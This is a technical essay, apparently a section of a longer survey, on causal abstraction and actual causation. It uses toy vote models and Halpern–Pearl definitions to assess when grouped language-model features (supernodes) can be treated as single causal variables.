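There are then two ways to work out the coarse result of an intervention. A researcher can carry it out in the detailed model and summarise the outcome, or translate it into coarse terms and carry it out in the coarse model. The coarse model is an abstraction of the detailed one if both routes always lead to the same place:

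τ(L(u, x)) = H(τ′(u), ω(x))

L is the detailed (low-level) model and H the coarse (high-level) one. The letter u stands for the background conditions, such as the prompt, and x for the detailed intervention. The maps τ′ and ω translate these two into coarse terms. The equation has to hold for all background conditions and for all interventions that the researcher allows. Now suppose that x and x′ are two detailed interventions that set the coarse variable to the same value, so that ω(x) = ω(x′). It follows that

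τ(L(u, x)) = τ(L(u, x′))

All detailed interventions that set the coarse variable to the same value must have the same coarse effects. Their detailed effects can differ, as long as the differences don't change the summary.

In *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (2017), Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues stated a version of this requirement for models with random background conditions and called the relation an *exact transformation*. They also require ω to preserve order. If one detailed intervention adds a step to another, its coarse counterpart must add a step to the other's coarse counterpart. Otherwise, a second step that is possible in the detailed model could be impossible in the coarse one.

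Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, found this definition too permissive, because the researcher can choose ω as well as the allowed interventions and the probabilities of the background conditions. If the only allowed intervention is to do nothing, and one background condition is certain, two unrelated models can be exact transformations of each other. They therefore derive ω from τ and require agreement under all background conditions.

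Their strictest version, *constructive abstraction*, divides the detailed variables into non-overlapping sets. Each coarse variable summarises one set, and one further set may contain variables that the coarse model leaves out. Every intervention on the coarse variables must also have a counterpart on the detailed variables. A supernode diagram has roughly this form, with one box for each set of features and a large remainder that the researcher has pruned or ignored.

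### Counting votes and weighing them

The eleven-feature vote passes this test. The token wins in all 462 configurations with exactly six active features and loses in all 462 with exactly five. Every other value of G also determines the outcome, so the count is an exact summary.

The number of active features may not determine the outcome when the features have unequal weights. For example, if features A and B each add 1 to a token's score, C adds 2, and the token wins with a score of at least 2, then C alone is enough for the token to win but A alone is not.

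| Active features | Count | Weighted sum | Does the token win? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | No |
| A alone, or B alone | 1 | 1 | No |
| C alone | 1 | 2 | Yes |
| A and B | 2 | 2 | Yes |
| C and one other | 2 | 3 | Yes |
| All three | 3 | 4 | Yes |

When the count is 1, the token sometimes wins and sometimes loses, so "set the count to 1" has no definite effect. Setting the weighted sum A + B + 2C does have a definite effect. For example, the token wins at a sum of 2 whether that sum comes from C alone or from A and B together.

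In a language model, the natural summary of a group for one token is the sum of its members' direct contributions to that token's score. A diagram that marks a group as "active" when most of its features are active is closer to using a count of active features, and can go wrong in the same way as a count.

### Several readers

A group usually affects more than one later feature. Call the later features its *readers*, and suppose that two readers respond to a pair of features whose activities, a and b, can be any number from zero up:

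R₁ = a + b

R₂ = a + 2b

If a researcher summarises the pair as a + b, a total of 2 could mean a = 2 and b = 0, or a = 0 and b = 2. R₁ is 2 in both cases, but R₂ is 2 in the first and 4 in the second. The summary a + 2b works for R₂ but fails for R₁. For example, a = 2, b = 0 and a = 0, b = 1 both give a total of 2, but R₁ is 2 in the first case and 1 in the second. Any other weighted sum fails for both readers. Keeping R₁ and R₂ as two coarse variables would work, but anyone who knows both can recover a and b, so the grouping would simplify nothing.

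(If a and b could only be 0 or 1, a + 2b would serve both readers. It takes a different value for each of the four combinations, so it too is just a record of which features are active.)

The general condition for readers that add up their inputs is short. Let wₖᵢ be the weight that reader k gives to member i. A single weighted sum s₁a₁ + s₂a₂ + … + sₙaₙ serves every reader if and only if

wₖᵢ = tₖ × sᵢ for every reader k and member i

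The readers' weights must be proportional to one another. One reader may respond ten times as strongly as another, since tₖ allows for differences in scale, but every reader must give the members the same relative weights. *Lost in Aggregation* (Tsao, Muandet and colleagues, 2026) derives the corresponding condition for a single outcome and a total whose weights are already fixed. It calls this condition *proportional aggregation* and finds it a demanding assumption in practice. For example, if economists treat years of education as one cause of wages, proportional aggregation implies that an extra year of kindergarten raises later wages as much as an extra year of high school.

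The absorbed "short" feature violates the condition. Parts of the model that use the first letter should respond to the general "starts with S" feature and to δ times the "short" feature, while parts that use the identity of the word should respond only to the "short" feature. The weighted sum that repaired the "starts with S" group therefore works for spelling but not for anything that depends on the word's meaning.

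Members can also be compared by the cosine similarity between their lists of effects on the readers. If proportionality holds, any two lists point in the same direction or exactly opposite directions, so their similarity is 1 or −1. ADAG's output similarity is a measure of this kind, with the likely answers as the readers. Members can still be inconsistent when their similarity is high. In the example above, a has effects of 1 and 1 while b has effects of 1 and 2, and the cosine similarity of these lists is 0.95.

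### Averages at both ends

Grouping the readers as well makes the condition easier to satisfy. If a researcher cares only about the total R₁ + R₂, which equals 2a + 3b, then that weighted sum is enough to summarize a and b.

Rubenstein and colleagues prove a general result of this type. Take n causes W₁ to Wₙ and m effects Z₁ to Zₘ, where each effect is a weighted sum of the causes plus noise. Suppose that the weights from any one cause to all the effects add up to the same number, a. Then the average cause and the average effect form an exact coarse model:

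average Z = (an/m) × average W + average noise

(The original paper prints the slope as a/m, but Beckers and Halpern's restatement gives the correct one.) Suppose each unit of W₁ adds 3 to Z₁ and 1 to Z₂, while each unit of W₂ adds nothing to Z₁ and 4 to Z₂. Each cause then has a total effect of 4 per unit. Raising W₁ by 2 raises Z₁ by 6 and Z₂ by 2. Raising W₂ by 2 leaves Z₁ unchanged and raises Z₂ by 8. Both interventions raise the average cause by 1 and the average effect by 4, although they change Z₁ and Z₂ by different amounts.

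For two supernodes joined by an arrow, this means that every feature in the source group should have the same total effect on the target group per unit of activity. If the totals differ, a weighted average can still work. Merging R₁ and R₂ into one target group also assumes that the features they affect next depend only on their sum. A feature that depends on R₂ alone would break the abstraction at that next step. Consistency is therefore a property of the whole diagram, and a researcher can't fully establish it by examining one supernode.

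The theorem allows only interventions that set all the causes, all the effects, or both. Rubenstein and colleagues stress that their results would fail for larger sets of interventions.

### Starting from the effects

In the examples so far, we start with a proposed summary and check whether it is consistent. Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2016), in *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems*, instead derive the summary from the effects of interventions. They put two detailed states of the cause in the same class if setting the system to either one gives the same probabilities for every possible outcome. The resulting *fundamental causal partition* is the coarsest division that keeps all the causal information, and the coarse variable is the class that the current state belongs to. Setting this variable therefore has an unambiguous effect on the outcome probabilities.

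The right variable depends on which effects the researcher wants to predict. In the vote, the eleven features have 2,048 possible states. If the only outcome is whether the token wins, the partition has two classes of 1,024 each, so even the count is more detailed than necessary. If the token's score also matters, there are twelve classes, one for each count from 0 to 11.

Chalupka and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated brain recording. They generated 10,000 images containing a horizontal bar, a vertical bar, both or neither. Horizontal bars tended to make 50 of 100 simulated neurons fire in a single pulse, and vertical bars tended to make the same 50 fire in a rhythm. The other 50 fired in a rhythm of their own half the time, regardless of the image. The algorithm clustered images by their estimated effects and recordings by how likely each image was to produce them. It recovered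 the four kinds of image and the four kinds of response.

Clustering the recordings by appearance would have split each kind of response in two, according to what the irrelevant neurons were doing. Grouping features by their descriptions carries a similar risk, as with the two look-alike features for green. The drawback of starting from effects is that it requires a lot of data. The simulation had only four kinds of cause, and the researchers could choose images that covered them all, but a few dozen continuous features have far too many possible states to test one by one.

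### Changing one member

Ablating a single feature often has no counterpart in the coarse model. In an example from Beckers and Halpern, 99 voters are split into three groups of 33, two advertisements affect everyone in a group in the same way, and the coarse model records only the number of yes votes from each group. Running an advertisement means the same thing in both models, but forcing voter 3 to vote yes has no counterpart in the coarse one, because the other 32 voters in the group can still vote either way and the group's total could be anything from 1 to 33.

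The same is true of the eleven features. Fixing F₁ at zero leaves the other ten free, so G could be anywhere from 0 to 10. Ablating F₁ lowers G to 10 when all eleven are active, but changes nothing on a prompt where F₁ is already inactive. No single instruction of the form "set G to this value" therefore matches the ablation on every prompt. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) treats such changes as partial interventions on a coarse variable and excludes them from the allowed interventions.

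A coarse model makes predictions about whole groups, so testing it by removing one feature requires an extra rule for how that removal changes the group's value. On a single prompt, a researcher can simply record what happens to the total. Single-feature ablations are still informative about the detailed model.

When features form a chain, suppressing the first Copenhagen feature also changes the later ones, whereas setting every feature in the chain at once overrides the links between them. The two interventions can therefore leave the group in different states, even if both were meant to "turn down Copenhagen".

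Overlapping groups are also hard to treat as separate variables. Beckers and Halpern describe a grid of 100 by 100 pixels, each black or white, and a coarse model that records the number of black pixels in the upper half and the number in the left half. The two halves share a quarter of the grid, so if the whole upper half is black, at least 2,500 pixels in the left half must be black too. A researcher can set both numbers together, within limits, but cannot set one and leave the other alone. The coarse model is still an abstraction, but not a constructive one. The groups for "blue" and "square" overlap in the same way if both include a feature for blue squares, so ablating "blue" would also remove part of "square".

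### Ambiguous interventions

The best-known example of an inconsistent summary is total cholesterol, which Rubenstein and colleagues take from Spirtes and Scheines (2004). Researchers once treated total cholesterol as a cause of heart disease and assigned patients to diets that would raise or lower it. Some experiments found that higher total cholesterol increased the risk of heart disease, and others found that it reduced the risk.

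Total cholesterol is the sum of LDL and HDL cholesterol. According to Rubenstein and colleagues, LDL raises the risk of heart disease and HDL lowers it. A diet can raise the total through either one, so "raise total cholesterol" describes interventions with opposite effects. Treating LDL and HDL as separate variables resolved this conflict, which more data on the total could not have done. A supernode that merges features promoting an answer with features suppressing it has the same defect, which is a good reason to prefer members whose effects have the same sign, as Ameisen and colleagues do.

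Agreement in sign doesn't remove the ambiguity, however. Tsao and colleagues give a formula for its size. Suppose that a researcher raises a total by one unit, and let dᵢ be the resulting change in component i and βᵢ the effect of each unit of that component on the outcome. The effect of the intervention is

β₁d₁ + β₂d₂ + … + βₙdₙ

For the total a + b and the reader a + 2b, the same one-unit rise can have very different effects:

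| Change in a | Change in b | Change in a + b | Change in a + 2b |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| 0 | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| +0.5 | +0.5 | +1 | +1.5 |
| +2 | −1 | +1 | 0 |

Tsao and colleagues ran a simulation with these weights. As they varied the change in component a from −2 to +2, the effect of a one-unit rise in the total fell from 4 to 0. A standard method that economists use to estimate effects without an experiment had a target value of 1.5 throughout, because the outside influence it relied on happened to move both components equally.

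Scaling a supernode by a common factor also picks one particular mix, since each member changes in proportion to its current activity. Suppose a is 4 and b is 1 on one prompt, and the values are reversed on another. Scaling the group so that a + b rises by one unit raises the reader by 1.2 on the first prompt and 1.8 on the second. The group would appear 50% stronger on the second prompt, although no connection in the model has changed.

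People handle this ambiguity easily in everyday life. Beckers and colleagues give the example of setting a room to 70°F. A heater could in principle reach that average by superheating one corner and freezing the rest, but nobody means this, and a fan makes it very unlikely. Beckers and colleagues propose stating this knowledge explicitly as an *intervention distribution*, which gives the probability of each detailed way of carrying out a coarse intervention. A claim about a supernode would then take the form "doubling this group, by scaling all its members equally, has this effect".

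### Confounding and the direction of arrows

Aggregation can also make variables appear to share a hidden common cause. *Meaningful Causal Aggregation and Paradoxical Confounding* (Zhu, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2024) describes two identical shops that each sell two products. The owners want to know how total sales affect revenue. Suppose the products cost $1 and $3, and their sales vary independently and by equal amounts.

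The owner of shop A changes total sales while keeping the mix of products that normally goes with each total. On average, an extra sale brings in $2, which is also what the shop's past records suggest. The owner of shop B lets sales of the $1 product vary as usual and uses advertising for the $3 product to reach the target. Here an extra sale brings in $3, and the relationship is

revenue = 3 × total sales − 2 × sales of the $1 product

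In past records, sales of the $1 product tend to be higher when total sales are higher. The last term therefore looks to the owner of shop B like a *confounder*, a factor that influences both the supposed cause and its effect and so distorts the relationship between them. But the detailed model has no confounder, because sales of the two products are independent and nothing else affects revenue. Zhu and colleagues show that the opposite can also happen: a detailed model can contain a confounder when the coarse one appears not to.

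The same mismatch could arise with a feature family. The family's total activity might predict a token's score with one slope across ordinary prompts and a different slope under steering. This could happen because the mix of active members under steering differs from the usual mix, so the different slopes don't establish that something outside the family drives both its activity and the token's score.

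Zhu and colleagues propose *natural* interventions as a partial remedy. These draw values for the detailed variables from the distribution they normally have at the chosen total. With these interventions, if the detailed model has no confounding, neither does the coarse one. In equilibrium physics, ordinary interventions are already natural, because the molecules of a gas have the same distribution whether an experimenter measures the pressure or sets it.

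Replacing a group's activity with values from a real prompt is close to a natural intervention, but multiplying it by −4 is not, because transcoder features don't normally take negative values. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the remedy is limited because the usual mix depends on the setting, so an effect measured on questions about capitals may not carry over to questions about sport.

Even the direction of an arrow can depend on the intervention. Janzing and Garrido Mejia (2022), in *Phenomenological Causality*, consider two pairs of variables in which X₁ causes Y₁ while Y₂ causes X₂:

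Y₁ = X₁

X₂ = Y₂

Someone who changes the average of X₁ and X₂ by moving X₁, and the average of Y₁ and Y₂ by moving Y₁, will find that the X average affects the Y average and not the reverse. Moving X₂ and Y₂ instead gives the opposite result. Janzing and Garrido Mejia conclude that the causal direction between the averages depends on the available actions as well as on the system.

Supernodes that span many layers, such as the Texas group in Gemma-2 2B, could easily have this structure. Suppose an early Texas feature promotes a middle-layer feature in another group, and a slightly later member of that group promotes a late Texas feature. Each group then acts on the other, so a diagram with a single arrow between them would be right for only some interventions. Dividing a group by layer can prevent this, but it adds boxes to the diagram. Lindsey and colleagues get a similar benefit by separating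 the planned "rabbit" from the later instruction to say it.

### Measuring the error

Exact consistency is rare outside toy cases, so researchers need to measure how far a coarse model falls short. Beckers and colleagues define the error as the largest possible distance between the results of the two routes:

error = largest value of d[τ(L(u, x)), H(τ′(u), ω(x))] over all allowed x and u

Here d measures the distance between coarse states, and τ′ is the translation of the background conditions that gives the smallest error. A model with an error of at most α is an *α-approximate abstraction*. Depending on what the researcher cares about, d might count only changes in the top answer or every change in probability.

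The worst case can be too pessimistic, because it gives full weight to interventions that would never occur. Beckers and colleagues therefore also define versions that average over background conditions, or over the different ways to carry out a coarse intervention. These choices matter a great deal. Take the three features with weights 1, 1 and 2, and a coarse model in which the token wins if at least two features are active. It is wrong only when C is active alone. If a wrong prediction counts as an error of 1, the same model can have any of these scores:

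| How the researcher combines the errors | Error |
|---|---|
| Worst setting of the features | 1 |
| Worst count, with every way of reaching it equally likely | 1/3 |
| All eight settings equally likely | 1/8 |
| All four counts equally likely, then every way of reaching each | 1/12 |

If C is usually the active feature when only one is active, the second figure rises towards 1. A low average error on the sampled interventions therefore may not hold for others.

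Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, tested more than thirty measures of this and other kinds on ten simulated systems, each with a known, correct coarse description. The systems included a gas, a population of predators and prey, several circuits, and a small transformer with weights compiled from a written program. For each system, they also constructed incorrect descriptions and checked which measures distinguished the correct description from the incorrect ones.

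Measures of how well a description fits the system's ordinary behaviour did poorly, as did measures based on sensitivity to inputs or on information content. Only some measures based on causal abstraction were reliable. A common one, *interchange intervention accuracy*, which Geiger and colleagues developed for neural networks, copies part of the network's internal state from one run into another and checks whether the output changes as the coarse model predicts. In six controlled tests with deliberately subtle faults, it detected only two. Because it checks only the output, a coarse model can score 100 percent and still be wrong about the intermediate steps.

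Méloux and colleagues' own measure, the *causal abstraction error*, detected all six faults. It averages the distance between the two routes over random interventions, including interventions on several variables at once. It also disturbs the detailed variables that the coarse model leaves out. If leaving them out is justified, this should change nothing in the coarse model. Without this check, the measure missed two faults.

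For most of the systems, about 30 random interventions were enough to distinguish a correct description from an incorrect one. Rarer faults take more interventions to find, in inverse proportion to how often they appear. In the three-feature example, the coarse model is wrong on one setting in eight, so a researcher would need 23 random settings for a 95 percent chance of catching the error.

The benchmark is a fair test of the measures because the right answers are known, but its systems are much tidier than a trained language model. The researchers also wrote every summary map by hand. A low error confirms that a map is consistent, but a sufficiently complicated map can be consistent without being a good explanation.

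### Which of these conditions supernodes have met

A supernode has to meet a weaker requirement than a feature family because it covers a single prompt, so the two routes need to agree only under that prompt's background conditions. Even so, Ameisen, Lindsey, Hanna, Patel, and Birardi and Paulo, with their colleagues, mostly intervene by scaling all the members of a group together. These interventions show that scaling the group has an effect, but they don't show whether a different mix with the same total would have the same effect.

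Two of their results bear on the question indirectly. Birardi and Paulo's automatic and human groups for Dallas redirected other prompts about equally often, although the automatic ones used far more features. Very different sets of features thus had similar coarse effects, but the test was lenient and allowed strengths to be adjusted, so it would have missed moderate differences. Shilov and colleagues studied six neurons for words that follow "an". Turning off any one of the six had almost no effect on the prediction, as expected if the effect depends on how many are active. The neurons are not equally strong, however, so the count may well predict the effect poorly when fewer remain active.

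The case for treating the character-count family as one causal variable is stronger, because Gurnee and colleagues changed the line breaks by swapping in the average state for another count, which is close to a natural intervention. Setting all ten features to zero matches no position on the curve, so a sensible coarse model would exclude that intervention.

Proportionality has been only partly tested. ADAG's similarity score comes closest to a full test, but it covers only effects on the final answer and gives little information about the features in between. The low silhouette scores of ADAG's clusters suggest that many members meet the condition only loosely.

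Hand-drawn diagrams would be most likely to fail the check on omitted variables. Randomising the features that Ameisen and colleagues leave out as necessary but boring would probably change the model's answer, while the diagram predicts no change. A researcher could avoid this failure by holding the omitted features at their original values, but the diagram would then describe the model only when those features are fixed.

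A direct test of a group would change the activations of individual features while keeping their weighted sum fixed. In the Texas group, for example, a researcher could raise three features and lower the other three so that their combined direct effect on the "say Austin" features stayed the same. If the group behaves as one variable, the probability of "Austin" and the activity of every other box in the diagram should hardly change.

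## Whether a group can be a cause when no member is

A group can meet every condition for a good coarse variable and still not be the cause of a particular answer. In the eleven-feature vote, where six active features are enough for the token to win, no single feature passes the but-for test. Philosophers and computer scientists have developed several theories of actual causation, mostly using stories about voters, vandals and assassins. These theories differ on whether the cause in this case is each feature, some set of features or the whole group.

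### The Halpern–Pearl definition

The most influential theory is the Halpern–Pearl definition, which exists in several versions. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) compares the "updated" 2005 version with a simpler "modified" one. Both have three clauses. Let X be the variable or set of variables in the candidate cause.

- AC1: X actually had the values in question, and the outcome actually occurred.
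- AC2: Changing X would have prevented the outcome, under certain permitted conditions.
- AC3: No smaller part of X satisfies AC1 and AC2.

AC3 is the minimality condition. Halpern points out that without it, if dropping a lit cigarette causes a fire, then so does dropping the cigarette and sneezing.

The versions differ in AC2. The updated version lets the researcher give some of the other variables, W, values that they did not actually have. Two things must then be true:

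- (a) With W changed in this way, changing X as well prevents the outcome.
- (b) With X at its actual value, the outcome still occurs, even if the researcher changes only some of W and holds any of the remaining variables at their actual values.

Requirement (b) excludes events that played no part in the outcome. In one of Halpern's examples, a prisoner dies if A loads B's gun and B shoots, or if C loads and shoots. A loads B's gun, but B doesn't shoot, and C kills the prisoner. If B had shot and C had not, A's loading would have mattered, so (a) holds. But if only C had acted differently, the prisoner would have survived even though A loaded the gun, so (b) fails and A's loading is not a cause.

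In the modified version, the researcher may hold the variables in W at their actual values while changing X, but may not set them to other values. Requirement (b) then holds automatically.

Under the updated version, W for F₁ can be five of the other ten features, set to 0. If F₁ is also set to 0, only five features remain active and the token loses, so (a) holds. If F₁ stays at 1, at least six features are active however many of the five the researcher switches off, so (b) holds. AC3 holds because a single variable has no smaller part. The same argument applies to every feature, so each of the eleven is a cause, and AC3 therefore rules out any larger set. Aleksandrowicz, Chockler and colleagues (2014) reach the same conclusion in *The Computational Complexity of Structure-Based Causality* about the voters in an election that one candidate wins 11 to 0.

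The modified version gives a different answer. Holding the other features at their actual values leaves them on, which doesn't lower the total. The researcher has to switch off at least six features to bring the total down to five, and AC3 excludes any set larger than six. The causes are therefore the sets of exactly six features, and a single feature is only part of a cause. There are 462 such sets, and each feature belongs to 252 of them.

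Halpern applies the same reasoning to a forest fire, though not to this vote. Lightning and a dropped match would each have started the fire alone. Under the modified version, the cause is the lightning and the match together. If the fire had needed both, each would have been a cause by itself. Under the updated version, each is a cause in both situations, and Halpern considers the distinction an advantage of the modified version.

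A group can therefore be a cause when no member is, under a respectable definition. In the eleven-member case, however, the groups that count as causes are the 462 sets of six, and the full set of eleven does not count.

### Sets that tip the result

The modified version picks out the smallest sets of active features whose reversal would change the result. With n active features, such a set has n − 5 members, whereas a smallest set sufficient to produce the result always has six. The two sizes are equal only when all eleven features are active. In a 9–2 vote, switching off four of the nine active features leaves five, one fewer than the token needs. The causes under the modified version are therefore sets of four, although four active features could never make the token win.

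| Active features | Size of a tipping set | Number of tipping sets | Size of a smallest sufficient set | Number of sufficient sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 6 | 462 | 6 | 462 |
| 9 | 4 | 126 | 6 | 84 |
| 7 | 2 | 21 | 6 | 7 |
| 6 | 1 | 6 | 6 | 1 |

When only six features are active, each is a cause by itself, yet nothing short of all six would be enough.

Experiments on real models can measure either kind of set. Oskin removed thirteen parts before the answer changed, which is a rough estimate of a tipping set, and found that a median of eight parts could produce the answer, which is a rough estimate of a sufficient set. The two figures need not agree because they estimate different sets.

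*What caused what?* (Albantakis, Marshall and colleagues, 2017) uses a different method to arrive at sufficient sets. It measures how much information the outcome gives about the state before it, assuming at first that every earlier state is equally likely. The cause of a single outcome is the set of inputs whose actual values become more probable by the largest factor once the outcome is known. If a set ties with a larger set that contains it, the smaller set is the cause.

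In the eleven-feature vote, the probability that six particular features are all active doubles exactly, from 1/64 at baseline to 1/32 given that the token won. For five particular features, it rises from 1/32 to 63/1,024, which is slightly less than double. For seven or more, it also exactly doubles, but any such set contains a set of six, and ties go to the smaller set. Albantakis and colleagues prove that, in general, when a unit of this kind fires, the number of active inputs in its cause equals its threshold. The cause therefore has six members in both the 11–0 vote and the 9–2 vote.

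Albantakis and colleagues also require that an outcome have at most one cause. When several sets tie, as all 462 do here, they leave it undetermined which is the cause. They assess effects separately and less strictly. Every active feature has the token's victory as its effect, and so does every set of two to six. The full set of eleven has no effect of its own on this account, because it adds nothing to what its parts guarantee.

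### The same group as one variable

The eleven features together fail the minimality condition under both versions of the Halpern–Pearl definition. Under the modified version, any six of them already satisfy the other clauses, and under the updated version, any one does. So if a researcher groups all eleven into one supernode, that supernode is not a cause in the detailed model.

If we replace the eleven features with a single variable G, the number of them that are on, then G = 11 passes the but-for test, so AC2 holds without fixing any other variables. Halpern notes that AC3, the minimality condition, "holds vacuously" for single variables, and proves that every version of the definition accepts a but-for cause. Neither point was about grouped variables, but both apply to G, so G = 11 is a cause under every version in the coarser model. The network itself hasn't changed, and setting G to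 zero still means switching off all eleven features.

Adding variables to the model can also turn a member that was not a cause into one. In another version of the forest fire, Halpern adds three variables that record whether the fire started from lightning only, from the match only or from both. The first two are 0. If we hold them there and remove the lightning, there is no fire, so the lightning becomes a cause by itself. We can change the vote in the same way by adding a variable for each winning count from six to eleven and letting the token win if any of these variables is 1. Only "exactly eleven" is 1. If we hold the others at 0 and switch off F₁, "exactly eleven" becomes 0, "exactly ten" stays at 0 and the token loses, so F₁ is now a cause, and so is every other feature by the same reasoning.

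| Variables in the model, besides the outcome | Causes under the modified version |
|---|---|
| Eleven features | Every set of six |
| Eleven features, plus a variable for each winning count | Each feature alone, and "exactly eleven" |
| Three groups, of five, three and three features | Every pair of groups |
| The count G | G = 11 |

Halpern is comfortable with this. If a model has variables for how the fire started, that suggests somebody cares how it started, and the verdict should reflect that. This seems right for forest fires but is more awkward for supernodes, because a researcher who groups some features and then reports that the group caused the answer has partly made the claim true by grouping them. Adding irrelevant features to the group wouldn't change the verdict. AC3 would exclude those features if they were separate variables, as it excluded the sneeze, but it doesn't apply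 to the parts of a single variable, so the definition doesn't determine which features to group.

Whether a feature counts as a cause also depends on how finely the outcome is described. Schaffer (2003), in *Overdetermining Causes*, discusses an argument by Martin Bunzl that overdetermination never happens. When two rocks hit a window at once, each affects exactly how it shatters, so each is necessary for that precise shattering. Similarly, if the outcome is "the token scored eleven" instead of "the token won", every feature passes the but-for test. Schaffer replies that describing outcomes this finely makes almost anything a cause, since even a dog barking in the distance slightly affects exactly how a murder happens. This objection applies to language models, where a great many active features probably shift the final probabilities by a negligible amount.

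### Whether each member is a cause

Schaffer defends *individualism*, the view that each of the two rock throws caused the window to shatter. The opposing view, *collectivism*, is that only the two throws together did. Schaffer traces it to John Mackie, David Lewis, Hugh Mellor and Daniel Hausman, who mostly reached it through their general theories of causation. Mackie and Lewis, for example, considered such cases intuitively unclear. The but-for test implies collectivism because the window would still have broken if one rock had not been thrown, but would not have broken if neither had. Mellor reasoned that a cause should raise the probability of its effect, which one rock cannot do if the other has already made the effect certain.

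On its own, the but-for test counts very many groups as causes. In the 11–0 vote, every set of six or more features passes it, which makes 1,024 sets. The modified Halpern–Pearl definition in effect also allows groups to be causes, but its minimality condition leaves only the 462 sets of exactly six.

Schaffer gives four arguments for individualism. First, each throw has the features we expect of a cause. It lets us predict and explain the breakage, a faster throw would have broken the window sooner, and we would blame the thrower. Second, an unbroken physical process connects each rock to the window. Third, if neither rock did anything by itself, it would be mysterious how the two together could break the glass. Fourth, collectivist intuitions seem to depend on wording, since people are inclined to treat "the firing squad" as a single cause but "nine riflemen" as separate causes.

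Some of these arguments do not apply to the vote. No single feature can make the token win, whereas either rock would have broken the window by itself. If the other ten features are each as likely to be on as off, learning that F₁ is on raises the probability of a win only from 50 to 62 percent, so it barely helps predict the answer.

The argument about powers does transfer to features. The group's push towards the token is the sum of its members' pushes, and it would be strange to credit the sum while denying that the members did anything. A collectivist can answer that adding to the token's score isn't enough to cause its win. Schaffer considers a similar answer about the rocks and calls it unprincipled, because the straw that breaks the camel's back also adds only a straw's weight. That comparison doesn't settle the matter, because the last straw made the difference and none of the eleven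 features did. The point about wording is also useful for reading supernode diagrams. A label such as "Texas" makes it easy to treat the whole group as the cause, but the label is no evidence about whether the members are causes too.

A pollution case by the legal scholar Richard Wright matches the vote more closely. *Are Citizens Causally Responsible for Voting Outcomes?* (Nick, 2021) applies it to elections. Seven people each emit one unit of pollution, and five units are enough to injure someone. Wright counts a condition as a cause if it is a *necessary element of a sufficient set*. Each unit qualifies because it belongs to a set of five that is enough to cause the injury, and the other four would not be enough alone. By the same test, every feature in the 11–0 vote is a cause.

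Beckers (2021), in *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation*, makes this idea precise and reaches the same conclusion. F₁ and five other active features together guarantee that the token wins, whatever the remaining five do. If F₁ is switched off, the other five no longer guarantee this. So F₁ is a cause, as is every other feature, and minimality rules out any larger group as a cause.

Beckers also proves that the modified Halpern–Pearl version fits the same idea under a weaker definition of "sufficient", in which a set is sufficient if the outcome follows when everything else is left alone. The five features are then sufficient without F₁, because the other five are still active. The two accounts therefore differ on whether the remaining features may vary when we test for sufficiency. For the vote, the dispute may be mostly about terminology. Beckers adopts Halpern's later suggestion to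 use "cause" for anything that is part of a cause under the modified version, which makes each of the eleven features a cause.

In *Indeterminacy in Causation*, Swanson rejects both individualism and collectivism. On Swanson's view, when two rocks break a window, it is indeterminate whether the first caused the breakage and indeterminate whether the second did, but it is determinately true that the window broke because one or the other was thrown. Swanson's main objection to individualism is that it assigns the same causal structure whether each rock was enough to break the window or both were needed. The difference matters in practice because stopping one throw would save the window only if both rocks were needed. The modified Halpern–Pearl version can draw this distinction too, but without indeterminacy, as the two forest fires show.

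Swanson's view can be extended to the vote, although Swanson does not do this. The natural candidates for the cause are the 462 sets of six features, and it would be indeterminate which set was the cause. The determinate cause would be that these six features were active, or those six, and so on through all the sets. That disjunction is true exactly when G is at least 6, so someone who finds it arbitrary to favour any one set could still say without hesitation that the group's count caused the answer.

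### Degrees of responsibility

A yes-or-no verdict can hide how close a vote was. Under the updated version, each of the winner's supporters is a cause in an 11–0 vote and in a 6–5 vote, although in the second any of them could have changed the result. Aleksandrowicz and colleagues describe a measure, due to Chockler and Halpern, that separates the two:

degree of responsibility = 1 / (k + 1)

Here k is the smallest number of other changes that would make the candidate cause decisive. In the 11–0 vote, five other voters have to switch before one voter's choice is decisive, so each voter has a responsibility of 1/6. In the 6–5 vote, k is 0 and each voter in the majority has a responsibility of 1. In a 9–2 vote, k is 3 and each voter in the majority has a responsibility of 1/4.

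These numbers add up to 11/6 in the 11–0 vote and to 6 in the 6–5 vote, so they are not shares of a whole. Swanson warns against saying that an overdetermining cause "partially" causes its effect, because that makes it look like one of several causes that were all needed. A responsibility of 1/6 is better read as a distance of five, meaning that five other things would have to be different before this feature mattered. Ablating a feature on its own shows only whether that distance is zero.

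Features with unequal effects are harder to treat. Halpern gives an example in which company A dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant into a river, company B dumps 60, and the fish die. If 120 kilograms were needed to kill them, each company is a but-for cause. If 50 were enough, each company is a cause under the updated version, and the two together are a cause under the modified version. If 80 were needed, only A is a cause under the modified version, because A's 100 kilograms were enough without B's. Under the updated version, B is also a cause, but only if A could have dumped some intermediate amount, such as 50 kilograms, that would have made B's contribution decisive.

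Feature activities are continuous, so intermediate values are nearly always available. In a model that adds up independent contributions, the updated version would therefore count every positive contributor as a cause, however small. The responsibility formula does little to correct this because it counts changes without considering their size. Company B gets a responsibility of 1/2 because the formula treats the change in what A dumped as one change, whatever its size. The measure works well for votes but would need some weighting by size before it could rank real features.

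### Whether the group competes with its members

A sceptic might object that a group is nothing more than its members. The eleven features together already push the token over the threshold, so treating the group as a twelfth cause would count their effect twice.

The objection fails because the group is not a twelfth contributor. Things can compete to be the cause only if they can vary independently, and nobody can switch off the group while all its members stay active. Schaffer similarly argues that the pair of rock throws is not distinct from the individual throws, so calling the pair a cause as well does not add to the redundant causes. Philosophers have a parallel debate about whether mental causes compete with the physical processes beneath them. Swanson reports Laurie Paul's proposal that objects at the two levels can share instances of a property, in which case "causal responsibility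 is shared, not overdetermined".

Albantakis and colleagues make it harder for a group to count as a cause. They allow only one cause per outcome, so a set competes with its subsets, and they choose the smaller set in a tie. However, they apply this rule within a single model and leave open how causes at different levels of description relate. If the model contains only G and the outcome, there is no smaller candidate, so their method identifies G = 11 as the cause.

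The features and G could instead go in the same model, which might seem simpler. In an example from Halpern, two people vote for a measure, a machine adds up the votes, and the measure passes if the total is at least 1. Under the modified version, the two votes together are a cause, and so is the machine's total. With eleven features and their tally G, every set of six features would be a cause, and so would G = 11, without conflict.

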